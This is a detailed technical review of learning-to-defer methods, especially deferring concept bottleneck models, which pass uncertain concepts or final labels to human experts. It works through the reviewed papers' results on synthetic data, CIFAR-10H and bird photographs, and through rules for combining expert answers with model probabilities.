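### Does the objective reward the right questions?

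Besides the missing loss for joint training, Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single expert, applies the same penalty λ for deferring a concept as for deferring the final label, and ignores relationships among concepts.

The error count creates another limit, which the paper does not list. A wrong concept adds 1 to the count whether or not it changes the final label. So if the expert is sufficiently better than the model at judging back colour, the system asks about it even when all the plausible species have the same back colour. The answer improves the concept list, which may matter to someone who reads it, but does not help identify the species.

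The system can also fail to ask when it should. Suppose the bill alone separates two species, the penalty λ for asking is 0.1, and the expert is 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right about the bill. If a wrong species does ten times as much harm as a wrong concept, asking reduces expected harm by 0.5, which is more than the penalty. But the expected error count falls by only 0.05, so the system does not ask.

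A separate deferral cost for each question would change the policy, but a larger weight on the species in the sum would not. The predictors share no parameters, so multiplying one predictor's whole loss by ten leaves its minimum where it was. Reducing λ for the bill from 0.1 to 0.01, by contrast, has the same effect as counting an error about the bill ten times. The theorem should still hold with separate costs, because the addition argument allows a different loss for each decision. A designer could also set a higher cost for asking about a species than about a wing colour. Each cost would still be the same for every photograph, but the importance of the bill depends on which species are plausible in a given photograph.

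*ReCAP* (2026) instead chooses concepts one at a time by their value for the label. One of its artificial tests shows why this is difficult. Of eight yes-or-no concepts, two reveal nothing about the label separately but together provide one full bit of information, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. This can happen, for example, when the label depends on whether two features match. A rule that scores each concept only by the information it immediately adds gives both a zero. A deferring concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it chooses concepts without regard to the label. It defers both to the expert if the expert's advantage on each exceeds λ.

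### True concepts in training, partly wrong ones in use

Under independent training, the deferral policy for the species also learns from true concept values, but in use it receives a mixture of the model's predictions and the expert's answers, some of which are wrong. The theorem applies to the values used in training, so it does not guarantee good deferral decisions on values that contain errors.

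Suppose the species predictor is right 95 percent of the time on true concept values, but only 75 percent of the time on the values it receives in use. An expert names the species correctly 85 percent of the time. At λ = 0.05, the expert should take over, because 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 is more than 0.75. But a policy trained on the true values compares 0.80 with 0.95 and leaves the decision to the model.

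This problem is especially severe in the bird data. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values. Pugnana and colleagues use the same concepts. If they also kept the species-level values, their species predictor learned from at most 200 different combinations, one for each species. If no two species share a combination, the true concept values always identify the species, and there is never a reason to ask the expert for it.

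Yet at λ = 0.1 the trained model still deferred about a quarter of the species decisions. These deferrals probably came from concept combinations that contained mistakes and so matched no species. Deferring can be sensible there, since an odd combination is a sign of a mistake. But the policy had no examples showing how often the species predictor fails on such combinations. And if a mistake happened to produce the exact description of another species, the combination would not look odd.

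Sequential training might help. The researchers would first train and freeze the concept predictors, then train the species predictor on their outputs, using the expert's answers wherever the concept predictors deferred. The predictors would share no parameters, so the addition argument should still apply, now to the kind of values the species predictor receives in use. The researchers would need to produce these values from photographs that the concept predictors had not trained on, because a network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data. They would also need to round the values to "yes" or "no" to limit leakage.

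### Concepts as reasons for deferring the label

A deferring concept bottleneck model lists the concepts it deferred, and Pugnana and colleagues propose using this list to explain what happens to the final label. An ordinary deferring classifier defers a photograph to a human without indicating what was difficult about it.

The sparrow example has three versions of the species probabilities: one uses the expert's answers to the five deferred concepts, one uses the model's own values for those five, and one uses the true values of all 112 concepts. The first two versions differ only in the five values, so those values account for the change from the wrong species to the right one. A person checking the decision can focus on looking for those five features in the photograph.

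As with the sparrow, asking about concepts can make it unnecessary to defer the label. But in two other photographs, one where the upper tail is out of view and one where the colour of the belly is, the simulated expert still gets some concepts wrong. Pugnana and colleagues argue that the model can be right to defer the species in such cases, because the concept answers are not enough to identify the bird. The explanation for a user might be that the system asked for the species because it could not establish the colour of the belly.

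That explanation is plausible, but the list of deferred concepts does not prove it. The species predictor receives only the concepts' final values, not which ones were deferred, so deferring the belly colour can't by itself cause the system to defer the species. A direct test is to change the belly colour in the concept list and run the species predictor again. If the output changes from "defer" to a species name, the belly colour affected the decision. Koh and colleagues use the same kind of test to explain ordinary predictions, such as checking whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were not marked as too narrow. Changing each of the 112 values in turn takes only 112 runs of a small network.

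The same test can't show why the system deferred a concept, because each concept predictor works directly from the encoder's numbers. The researchers themselves noticed the grass in front of the sparrow and suggested it as a reason. They illustrate their explanations with five photographs but do not measure whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

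## What happens when the expert is good at one level and poor at the other?

Pugnana and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could set an expert's accuracy on concepts and on final labels separately. They generated 1,000 examples, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. They simulated nine kinds of expert, one for each combination of 100, 80 or 60 percent accuracy on concepts and on final labels.

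For each combination, they trained one system that could defer at both levels, one that could defer only on concepts, and one that could defer only on the final label. A system that never defers gets about 84 percent of concepts and 83 percent of final labels right on these data.

Four of the nine combinations are enough to separate the effects of expertise at the two levels. The table shows team accuracy when asking is free (λ = 0), with concept coverage and then final-label coverage in brackets.

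| Expert on concepts | Expert on labels | Can defer both | Can defer only concepts | Can defer only the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% (0%, 0%) | 90.9% (0%, 100%) | 100% (100%, 0%) |
| 80% | 100% | 100% (44%, 0%) | 82.1% (42%, 100%) | 100% (100%, 0%) |
| 60% | 100% | 100% (97%, 0%) | 82.9% (97%, 100%) | 100% (100%, 0%) |
| 100% | 80% | 92.1% (0%, 92%) | 90.9% (0%, 100%) | 84.1% (100%, 96%) |

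The scores of 100 percent don't measure the model's performance. If the expert always knows the label and there is no penalty for asking, the system leaves every final decision to the expert.

The other scores are averages over five training runs, and small differences between them mean little. With 200 test examples, a score of 83 percent could easily have been three points higher or lower on a different sample. All the runs used the same split of the data, so the spread between runs does not include this sampling error.

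Pugnana and colleagues tried two versions of the training loss, which are identical when the expert is never wrong, so the runs with a perfect expert accidentally repeat the same experiment. At λ = 0.1, the system that could defer only the label scored 88.0 percent in one set of these runs and 92.2 percent in the other, a difference due only to chance. The researchers also tried both versions with independent and with joint training, so most comparisons exist in four sets of runs, and it is worth checking whether a difference appears in all four.

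### Good on concepts, weaker on labels

The last row of the table describes an expert who is always right about concepts but right about only 80 percent of labels. Deferring concepts to this expert raises the system's label accuracy from about 83 percent to 91 percent, or to 92.5 percent in the repeat. Deferring only the label raises it by about one percentage point at most. The system that can defer both scores 92 percent, about the same as the one that can defer only concepts.

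The deferral rule predicts this result. The expert is slightly less accurate on labels than the unaided model, and the model improves further once it has the right concepts. The expert should therefore decide only the few labels on which the model has less than an 80 percent chance of being right. The full system handed 8 percent of the labels to the expert.

Even when every concept was correct, about 8 percent of the labels were wrong. Either the concepts do not fully determine the label, or 800 examples were too few to learn how they determine it.

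### Good on labels, weaker on concepts

When the expert was perfect on labels but right on 80 percent of concepts, the system that can defer only concepts sent the expert about 58 percent of all concept values. Its concept accuracy rose from about 84 percent to 88 percent, but it got only 82 percent of the labels right, no better than a system that never asks.

The experiment does not distinguish between several possible reasons for this. The simplest is that concept accuracy improved too little. Perfect concept answers raise concept accuracy by about 15 points and label accuracy by 8 or 9. If the effect is proportional, a 4-point gain in concept accuracy should raise label accuracy by about 2 points, or four of the 200 test examples.

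Another comparison supports this. When the concept predictors shared part of their network instead of being entirely separate, the model's own concept accuracy rose by about two points, but its label accuracy also stayed at about 83 percent. No expert was involved in that improvement, so expert mistakes cannot explain why label accuracy did not rise with it.

Another possible reason is that the expert's mistakes do more damage than the model's. The expert answered 58 percent of the concept questions and got a fifth of those wrong, which is about 11.6 percent of all concept values. The system's total error rate was 12.1 percent, so almost every wrong value came from the expert. The model was right on about 99 percent of the values it kept.

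| Concept decisions | Share of all decisions | Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 42% | about 99% | 80% |
| Deferred to the expert | 58% | about 74% | 80% |

So the policy chose sensible questions, but the expert made only slightly fewer mistakes on the deferred values than the model would have. When the model gets a concept wrong, it has usually chosen the value that is more common for similar inputs, and that value may still point to the right label. The simulated expert's mistakes are random, so they are unrelated to the input.

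An expert who is right on only 60 percent of concepts has almost no effect. Few concepts are uncertain enough for this expert to improve on the model, so the system predicted 97 to 98 percent of all concepts itself, even though there was no penalty for asking.

These results also cover an expert who is right 80 percent of the time at both levels, because a system that defers at only one level is unaffected by the expert's accuracy at the other. With this expert, label accuracy is about 82 percent when the system defers only concepts and 84 percent when it defers only the label, and neither is clearly better than not asking.

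### Did the policy learn how accurate the expert is?

The system had to infer the expert's accuracy from the training examples. The deferral cost λ offers a way to check whether it did. Because the model's chance of being right on a yes-or-no concept is never below 50 percent, asking an expert who is right 80 percent of the time should stop being worthwhile at λ = 0.3. The limit is λ = 0.5 for a perfect expert and λ = 0.1 for one who is right 60 percent of the time.

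The next table shows the share of concepts that the full system kept.

| Expert on concepts | Asking should stop at | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | λ = 0.5 | 0% | 24% | 48% | 80% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 80% | λ = 0.3 | 44% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | λ = 0.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For all three experts, the system stopped asking close to the predicted point. This is good evidence that it learned how accurate each expert was on average.

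The simulated expert makes mistakes at random, at the same rate on every concept and every example, so the system can learn only the expert's average accuracy. The results therefore don't show that it can learn *where* an expert is accurate, which is the main purpose of learning to defer. A real expert who was reliable on some concepts and careless on others would be a harder test, but deferral would also help more.

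How closely the system follows the rule depends on the loss. The table above is for the asymmetric softmax loss, which gives the expert a separate probability. Pugnana and colleagues also tried the older cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses with a perfect expert.

| Loss | Concepts kept at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric softmax | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| One-versus-all | 0% | 27% | 99% |
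| Cross-entropy | 26% | 38% | 83% |

With cross-entropy, the system predicted a quarter of the concepts itself when asking a perfect expert carried no penalty (λ = 0), and still asked about 17 percent when it should have asked about none (λ = 0.5). The behaviour at λ = 0 probably arises because, when the model is almost certain of a concept and the expert is always right, cross-entropy training gives the correct answer and "defer" nearly equal shares, so small random differences in training decide between them. This did little harm, because the concepts the system predicted itself were mostly easy ones, and 99 percent of all concept values were still correct. The same explanation does not apply at λ = 0.5, where the penalty for asking outweighed any possible benefit.

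### When questions have a cost

At λ = 0.1, a perfect label expert no longer decides everything, so the results reveal more about how the two levels work together.

| Expert on concepts | Expert on labels | Can defer both | Can defer only concepts | Can defer only the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98.0% (24%, 65%) | 91.9% (23%, 100%) | 88.0% (100%, 83%) |
| 80% | 100% | 90.1% (80%, 74%) | 83.4% (79%, 100%) | 88.0% (100%, 83%) |
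| 60% | 100% | 89.4% (100%, 78%) | 83.0% (100%, 100%) | 88.0% (100%, 83%) |
| 100% | 80% | 88.5% (24%, 98%) | 91.9% (23%, 100%) | 82.5% (100%, 100%) |

If the expert is perfect at both levels, deferring both concepts and labels is clearly better than deferring only one. If the expert is right on only 80 percent of concepts, deferring concepts as well as labels adds little or nothing. In that case, the full system scored 90.1 percent with one version of the loss and 90.6 percent with the other, while the system that could defer only labels scored 88.0 and 92.2 percent.

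Pugnana and colleagues point out that, with perfect experts, the full system relies on the expert for fewer labels than an ordinary deferring network without concepts. At λ = 0.05, the full system predicted 30 percent of the labels itself, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary network. At λ = 0.15, the figures were 83 and 55 percent. But this comparison leaves out the full system's questions about concepts. To predict those labels, it also asked the expert about 92 percent of the concepts at λ = 0.05 and 64 percent at λ = 0.15.

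Pugnana and colleagues changed how they describe this trade-off. In the abstract of their March 2025 preprint, they write that the model performs well "at the cost of deferring more to humans". In the NeurIPS abstract later that year, they write that it does so "by deferring only when needed". The earlier wording better describes the preprint's results on artificial data, where the system asked a perfect expert about three quarters of the concepts even at λ = 0.1.

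### Worse concepts did not lead to more deferred labels

The system handed over fewer labels when the concept expert made mistakes, even though those mistakes make the label predictor less reliable and so should lead the system to hand over more. With a perfect label expert and λ = 0.1, the system kept 65 percent of the labels when the concept expert was perfect, 74 percent when the concept expert was right 80 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the concept expert was right 60 percent of the time. The standard deviations between runs were large, at 13 to 18 points, but the system kept the fewest labels with perfect concept answers in all four sets of runs.

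This led to a large penalty. The label expert in these runs is never wrong, so every wrong label comes from the model, and we can calculate the penalty for the label decisions exactly. The table leaves out the penalty for asking concept questions.

| Source of the concept values | Labels kept | Model's accuracy on those | Label errors plus deferral cost, per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and perfect expert | 65% | 97% | 2.0 + 3.5 = 5.5 |
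| Model and 80% expert | 74% | 87% | 9.9 + 2.6 = 12.5 |
| Model and 60% expert | 78% | 86% | 10.6 + 2.2 = 12.8 |
| Model alone | 83% | 86% | 12.0 + 1.7 = 13.7 |

Unless the concept expert was perfect, the system would have done better to hand over every label, which would have led to no errors and a total penalty of exactly 10 per 100 examples. The policy should let the model decide a label only if the model has at least a 90 percent chance of being right, but the model was right on only 86 or 87 percent of the labels it decided.

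One likely cause is independent training, because the label predictor learned when to defer by training on true concept values, but in use it receives values that are partly wrong.

This can't be the whole explanation, because joint training with the 80 percent concept expert still gave penalties above 10 (11.5 and 13.4 for the two versions of the loss). In joint training, the label predictor learns from the same mixture of model and expert values that it will receive in use, so its policy could adapt to mistakes in those values. The small training set may be part of the problem, since a policy learns to rely on the model too much if the model has closely fitted its 800 training examples.

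Neither explanation accounts for why the system deferred *fewer* labels. Predicted concept values may look more typical than true ones. When an example has an unusual feature, the concept predictor tends to replace it with the usual one, and the label predictor then receives an ordinary-looking list that does not trigger deferral. Measuring how often this happens would require the individual predictions.

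### Experts who lower accuracy without being asked

In the bottom row of the λ = 0.1 table, the expert is perfect on concepts and right on 80 percent of labels. Oddly, the system that can defer at both levels scores 88.5 percent, while the one that cannot defer the label scores 91.9 percent. The expert's mistakes can explain very little of this gap, because the full system defers only 2 percent of the labels.

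The case is even clearer at λ = 0.15, where the full system defers no labels and has nearly the same concept accuracy as the system that defers only concepts, about 99 percent. Yet it gets only 86.4 percent of the labels right, compared with 90.7 percent for the concept-only system. The full system does worse in all four sets of runs, by two to six points. At λ = 0 there is no consistent gap.

The likely cause is the part of the training loss that discourages deferring to an expert who is wrong. This part also causes underfitting. It has no weight at λ = 0 and grows with λ and with the number of mistakes the expert makes.

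The concept results fit this explanation well. At λ = 0.5 the system never asks about a concept, so the expert's answers can affect the result only through training. A concept predictor with no option to defer is right about 84 to 85 percent of the time.

| Expert in the training data | Concepts kept at λ = 0.5 | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 100% of concepts | 100% | 83.9% |
| Right on 80% | 100% | 82.5% |
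| Right on 60% | 100% | 81.3% |

The worse the expert was during training, the worse the model became, even though the expert answered no concept questions once the model was in use. The results were nearly the same when the loss included Liu and colleagues' remedy for underfitting.

Including a poor expert can therefore do harm even when the deferral cost is high. If past answers show that an expert is less accurate than the model on every kind of final label, it is safer to train the label predictor without a "defer" output and let the expert help only with concepts. Likewise, if the expert is useful only for labels, it is safer to train the concept predictor without a "defer" output. Pugnana and colleagues built both of these simpler systems as comparisons, but either could also be the better choice in practice.

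### Two experiments with photographs

Pugnana and colleagues also tested two uneven experts on real photographs, running each experiment three times. The expert for everyday images was perfect on concepts but made mistakes on labels, while the expert for birds made mistakes on concepts but always named the right species.

The captions to the preprint's plots describe these experts the other way round, but the results agree with the main text. On the birds, accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent when the penalty for asking is small, a level that requires an expert who knows every species. On the everyday images, accuracy stops at 98.4 percent even with no penalty for asking.

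### Everyday images with real human labels

The everyday images come from CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that people labelled. These labels are the only real human answers in the experiments. The dataset has no human answers about concepts, so the researchers gave each class a fixed list of 16 concept values and simulated an expert who always gave the correct values.

At λ = 0, the full system did much better than the alternatives.

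| System | Accuracy on the final label |
|---|---|
| Can defer both | 98.4% |
| Ordinary deferring network without concepts | 94.7% |
| Can defer only the label | 91.9% |
| Can defer only concepts | 90.7% |

The full system kept 81.6 percent of the labels, with no measurable variation between runs. The 16 concepts cannot separate deer from cats, two classes that together make up about a fifth of the images, and this may explain the figure. If the concepts identify all the other classes, a system with perfect concept answers needs a person only for the deer and the cats.

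The other results fit this explanation. A system that can defer only concepts would get the 81.6 percent right and have to guess between deer and cat on the remaining 18.4 percent. Guessing would add 9.2 points, for a total of 90.8 percent, close to the measured 90.7. In the full system, people add 16.8 points by labelling those images, so they are right on about 91 percent of them, which is close to the accuracy of human annotators on cats.

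The experiment clearly shows that deferring the label can make up for missing concepts, but it is less informative about how well a fallible person and a model work together. Sixteen correct answers about an image's class are nearly enough to identify it, so most of the 98.4 percent comes from the simulated concept expert. The ordinary deferring network could ask only the real people, who are right about 95 percent of the time on average, and it scored about the same.

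The experiment's combination of experts is also unlikely in real life. Someone who mistakes a deer for a cat in a blurred photograph would probably get some of the animal's features wrong too, but in this experiment the concept answers for that image are all correct.

The advantage disappears when the penalty for asking the expert is high. At λ = 0.5, the full system scored 82.9 percent and the ordinary deferring network scored 87.8 percent. Without much help from the expert, the incomplete concepts limit the full system's performance.

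### Birds with uncertain concept answers

For the bird data, Pugnana and colleagues randomly generated the expert's answers to the 112 concept questions, following the approach of Collins and colleagues. They based the expert's mistakes on how sure the original annotators had said they were. This is more realistic than the artificial data because the expert is less reliable on features that people found hard to judge.

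When λ was 0.05 or less, the system deferred nearly every species decision, so its accuracy was close to 100 percent whatever the concept values were. It kept 74.6 percent of the species decisions at λ = 0.1 and 88.9 percent at λ = 0.5. It still deferred 11 percent despite the high penalty for deferring because, with 200 species, the model's best guess is often less than 50 percent likely to be right. On the artificial data, the system kept every label at λ = 0.5.

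Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9 percent, which leaves nearly six wrong concepts per photograph. The full system's species accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a system that could defer only the species. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong has no advantage.

That conclusion is too broad. In the photograph of the sparrow in the grass, five answers from this same expert changed the species prediction from wrong to right, so deferring concepts can help in individual cases even if it makes no measurable difference on average. Better concepts also have less room to improve the results when the expert is perfect on species. The system probably asked for the species anyway on some of the photographs where better concepts would have helped most. An expert who was less reliable on species would allow a fairer test of concept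 deferral.

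## Is it better to combine the expert's answer with the model's than to accept it unchanged?

When a system defers, it discards its own prediction for that case. If the expert answers "wren", the final label is "wren", even if the model gave that label a probability near zero. A system can instead combine the two by using the expert's answer as evidence to update the model's probabilities. In principle this can't do worse than deferral, because one possible combination rule is to accept the expert's answer unchanged.

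Suppose the model gives species A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1, and the expert says B. To use her answer, the system needs to know how often she says B when the bird is really an A, a B or a C. If she is 80 percent accurate and her mistakes fall evenly on the other two species, the figures are 10, 80 and 10 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the matching figure:

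A: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, B: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, C: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing by the total of 0.24 gives B a probability of 0.67 and A a probability of 0.29, so the system answers B. If she is only 60 percent accurate, the products are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.02, which gives A a probability of 0.50 and B a probability of 0.43. Her answer then lowers the model's confidence in A but doesn't change its prediction.

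Deferral would make the same decisions here. It would accept the 80 percent expert's answer and never consult the 60 percent expert. Combining the answers improves accuracy only when the expert and the model are about equally reliable, as the next table shows for this photograph.

| Expert's accuracy | Model alone | Expert alone | Combined | What the combined system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% | Always answers A |
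| 70% | 70% | 70% | 73.5% | Accepts "B" but answers A if she says "C" |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% | Always accepts her answer |

Even this gain disappears on yes-or-no questions, unless the expert is wrong more often than right. For a given photograph, a rule for combining her answer with the model's prediction can only follow her answer, reverse it, or ignore it and always give the same one. A good deferral policy already chooses between following and ignoring her, so combining can make a concept value such as "striped wing" more accurate only by reversing her answer.

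Combining the two answers gives a more informative probability than accepting the expert's unchanged. If the model is 70 percent sure that the wing is striped and an expert who is 80 percent accurate says it is not, the combined probability of stripes is 37 percent. Deferral would record a definite "no". However, the digit experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests that a second stage trained only on definite values may make poor use of such intermediate probabilities.

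Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested this kind of rule on photographs labelled by real people. They described people's mistakes with a confusion matrix, a table of how often people gave each answer for each true class.

| Photographs | Model's errors | Human errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
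| CIFAR-10H, 10 classes | 6.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 classes, distorted images | 11.1% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

In one photograph, a person mistook a bear for a dog. The model assigned "bear" a probability of 78 percent, and combining the two answers only lowered it to 74 percent. Combining answers produced large gains over the person or the model alone, but it required a human answer for every image and was not compared with a deferral policy.

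The result also depends on how well calibrated the model is. If the model in the first example had overstated its confidence as 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, its answer would have outscored even the 80 percent expert's, by 0.09 to 0.056. Kerrigan and colleagues found that an overconfident model moves the combined error rate towards its own, while an underconfident one moves it towards the human's. They therefore corrected the model's calibration before combining its answers with the human's.

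### An expert who is wrong in a predictable way

The deferral losses described earlier use only whether the expert was right, while combination also uses which wrong answer she gave. Suppose an expert often mistakes species C for species B, and says B for 5 percent of A's, 15 percent of B's and 80 percent of C's. With the same model probabilities, her answer "B" gives products of 0.035, 0.03 and 0.08, so the most probable answer is C, at 55 percent. Deferral could never produce this answer, because neither the model nor the expert had named C, so deferral's ceiling on team accuracy does not apply to combination.

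An expert's answer is useless only if she is equally likely to give it whatever the truth is. On a yes-or-no question, an expert who is right 20 percent of the time, both when the true answer is yes and when it is no, is as informative as one who is right 80 percent of the time, provided the system knows to reverse the first expert's answers. An expert who is right 50 percent of the time in both cases adds nothing.

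*To Ask or Not to Ask* gives an example with four possible conditions in which deferral diagnoses only half of the patients correctly. Suppose the doctor can always tell whether the condition is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4, but has to guess within the pair. If the model has narrowed the conditions to 1 and 3 and the doctor guesses 2, the guess rules out condition 3, so the patient has condition 1. A system that accounts for how the doctor guesses can diagnose every patient correctly, even though half of the doctor's answers are wrong.

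On real x-rays, the gains were much smaller. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest x-rays and asked whether each patient was healthy. When a simulated physician gave only that verdict, combining did no better than deferral, as one would expect for a yes-or-no question. They then gave the system the share of physicians who had seen each of four conditions on the x-ray, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. With this information, combining beat deferral by up to about 5 percent, with the largest gain when the model decided a tenth of the cases without help.

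Those four shares resemble answers about concepts, so the result suggests that asking for concepts can be more useful than asking for a verdict. But each share pools the opinions of at least three physicians, while the verdict is modeled on a single physician's, so part of the gain may come from the extra opinions.

### When the expert and the model make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that, for a given true label, the expert's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the same shadow misleads both, the rule counts one piece of evidence twice.

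The error grows with the number of experts. Suppose a model gives a 95 percent probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", and three experts, each 80 percent accurate, all say "yes". If their mistakes are independent, the probability of "yes" is 77 percent, and the system should answer "yes". If they always agree because they rely on the same clue, their three answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of "yes" is 17 percent.

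Adding more experts does not necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) studies language models that grade answers. It proves that if a hidden factor affects all the judges, a rule that combines their votes as if they were independent can remain worse than the best rule, no matter how many judges vote. One remedy, used by Trick and Rothkopf (2021) in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, is to estimate the correlation and include it in the calculation. The successful methods that Peng and colleagues survey either rely on independent predictions or learn from data how the parties behave together.

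Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the model and the expert see the same input in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. If the model already gives the exact probability of every label for a photograph, an expert who sees only that photograph can add no information. They proved that the confusion-matrix rule still changes the probabilities, making them worse.

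They then varied the model's calibration and combined each version with human answers from ImageNet-16H. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. In a test on skin lesions with simulated experts, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the expert saw the same images as the model, but the best-calibrated version did best when the expert used only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. Kerrigan and colleagues had found only weak dependence between people and models on ImageNet-16H, and a clear gain from combining them, so double counting can distort the probabilities without cancelling the benefit.

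Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the expert's answer with the model's is suitable when the expert has information the model lacks. A deferral policy can use only the expert's average accuracy on similar cases. Suppose a doctor is right 95 percent of the time for half of the patients with similar x-rays, because their history is revealing, and 55 percent for the other half. Her average is 75 percent, so if the model is 80 percent accurate, the policy would never ask her. If she also reported whether the history was revealing, the system could follow her on the first half and the model on the second, and be right 87.5 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, her answer without that report would not be enough to achieve this.

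### DeCoDe: model, expert or both

A system can also learn when to combine the expert's answer with its own. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept bottleneck model with an extra channel for information that the concepts miss. A small network called a gate uses the predicted concepts to select the model's prediction, the expert's answer or both. Another network then produces the final label from that selection.

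Nobody can label the ideal choice for each training image, so the researchers derive a target from who was right.

| Model's prediction | Expert's answer | Target for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Model alone |
| Wrong | Right | Expert alone |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both |

The target is "both" only when neither the model nor the expert is right, which is odd. This does not teach the gate to combine their answers when they disagree and both are plausible, although combining two wrong answers can sometimes give the right one. The researchers also describe a softer target that gives each option some probability. The rest of the training loss rewards a correct final label and penalizes involving the expert, with the same penalty for "expert alone" as for "both". An ideal system would therefore never need "expert alone", because it could choose "both" and ignore the model's prediction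 without a larger penalty.

He and colleagues simulated the expert by making 10, 30 or 50 percent of her final labels wrong. She never answers questions about concepts, so these experiments don't test an expert who is unreliable on concepts. The next table gives the accuracy of the underlying model without her help.

| Images | Concepts | Classes | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
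| Birds | 112 | 200 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 2 | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Faces | 6 | 256 | 90.7% | 35.3% |

Even accurate concepts may reveal little about the label, as with the faces. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so they can't distinguish 256 classes. If errors were independent, 90.7 percent accuracy on each concept would make all six right for only about 56 percent of faces. So an expert who can name the class is valuable even when many of her answers are wrong.

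The researchers compared DeCoDe with three deferral methods as the expert's share of the work increased.

| Images | 10% of expert labels wrong | 30% or 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Slightly behind one deferral method when the expert helps rarely, ahead when she helps more | Gains grow as she helps more |
| Skin lesions | Competitive with the deferral methods | Gains grow as she helps more |
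| Faces | Keeps improving as she helps more, while the deferral methods level off or decline | Same pattern |

A version of DeCoDe without the "both" option did much worse when the expert's labels were poor, which suggests that much of DeCoDe's advantage came from combining the expert's answer with the model's.

Simulated noise may exaggerate that advantage. Suppose an expert is right about half of the birds and her mistakes fall evenly on the other 199 species. She gives any particular wrong answer only about 0.25 percent of the time. If the model gives species A a probability of 90 percent and species B 5 percent, and she says B, combining their answers raises the probability of B to about 91 percent. But a real birder's mistakes fall mostly on lookalikes. If she mistakes 40 percent of species A birds for B, the same answer leaves A far more likely than B.

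The skin result is puzzling for a different reason. There are only two classes, so if "50 percent noise" means that half of the labels are flipped at random, the expert's answers are no better than random guesses and can't be the source of the growing gains.

The researchers also tried a gate that takes the image as input instead of the concepts. On birds, with an expert who was right 70 percent of the time, the image gate did slightly better when she helped rarely, and the concept gate did better when she helped more often.

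### Correcting an answer after asking for it

For numerical predictions, a simple correction can make a poor expert useful. Suppose a forecaster is always exactly 2 degrees too high, so her squared error is 4. The model's average squared error is 1, and asking her adds a penalty of 0.5. A system that must accept her answer unchanged never asks, because its total loss would be 4.5 instead of 1. A system that subtracts 2 from her answer has a total loss of only 0.5.

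Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, studied a system that has to learn such corrections while in use. In each round, it has its own prediction *h*. It can use *h*, or choose an expert and fix a correction function Δ *before* paying for her answer *M*. If it asks, its final prediction is

*M* + Δ(*M* − *h*)

The correction, Δ, depends on how far the expert's answer is from the model's, so the model's prediction still affects the result. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias, rescale the expert's answer or treat large disagreements differently from small ones. The system learns the true outcome after every round but sees only the expert answers it has requested.

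A useful expert seems unhelpful until the system has learned to correct her answers. If the system stops asking her too soon, it never learns the correction. The method therefore adds a bonus to the estimated value of asking when that estimate is uncertain, and allows for the errors that remain while the system is still learning the correction.

The researchers proved that, with high probability, the total excess cost over *T* rounds is at most a constant times √*T* × log(*T* + 1). They measure the excess against an ideal policy that knows all the relevant probabilities but must also choose the expert and the correction before seeing the expert's answer. The bound on the average excess per round falls about fivefold between 100 and 10,000 rounds. The proof assumes bounded errors, a fixed model that gives the best corrections, and expected losses that are linear in the known features. In the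 experiments, they chose the method's constants by validation instead of using the values the proof requires.

They compared it with seven methods that use expert answers unchanged. Costs are squared errors plus fees.

| Data | With correction | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.49 | 4.61 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.73 | 4.02 | 7.3% |
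| Delhi weather | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.7% |

When the researchers raised the fee for asking fiftyfold on the Jena data, the share of rounds in which the system asked fell from 96 to 0.1 percent, and its lead almost disappeared. When they added the same correction method to a simpler rule for choosing whom to ask, that rule matched theirs on three of the four data sets, so most of the gain seems to come from the correction itself. The experts were simulated sensors and other models, whose biases may be steadier than a person's.

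### Giving the expert more information

The system can also give information to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses an expert and a source of extra information to give that expert, such as a retrieved document. It makes both choices before seeing what the source contains.

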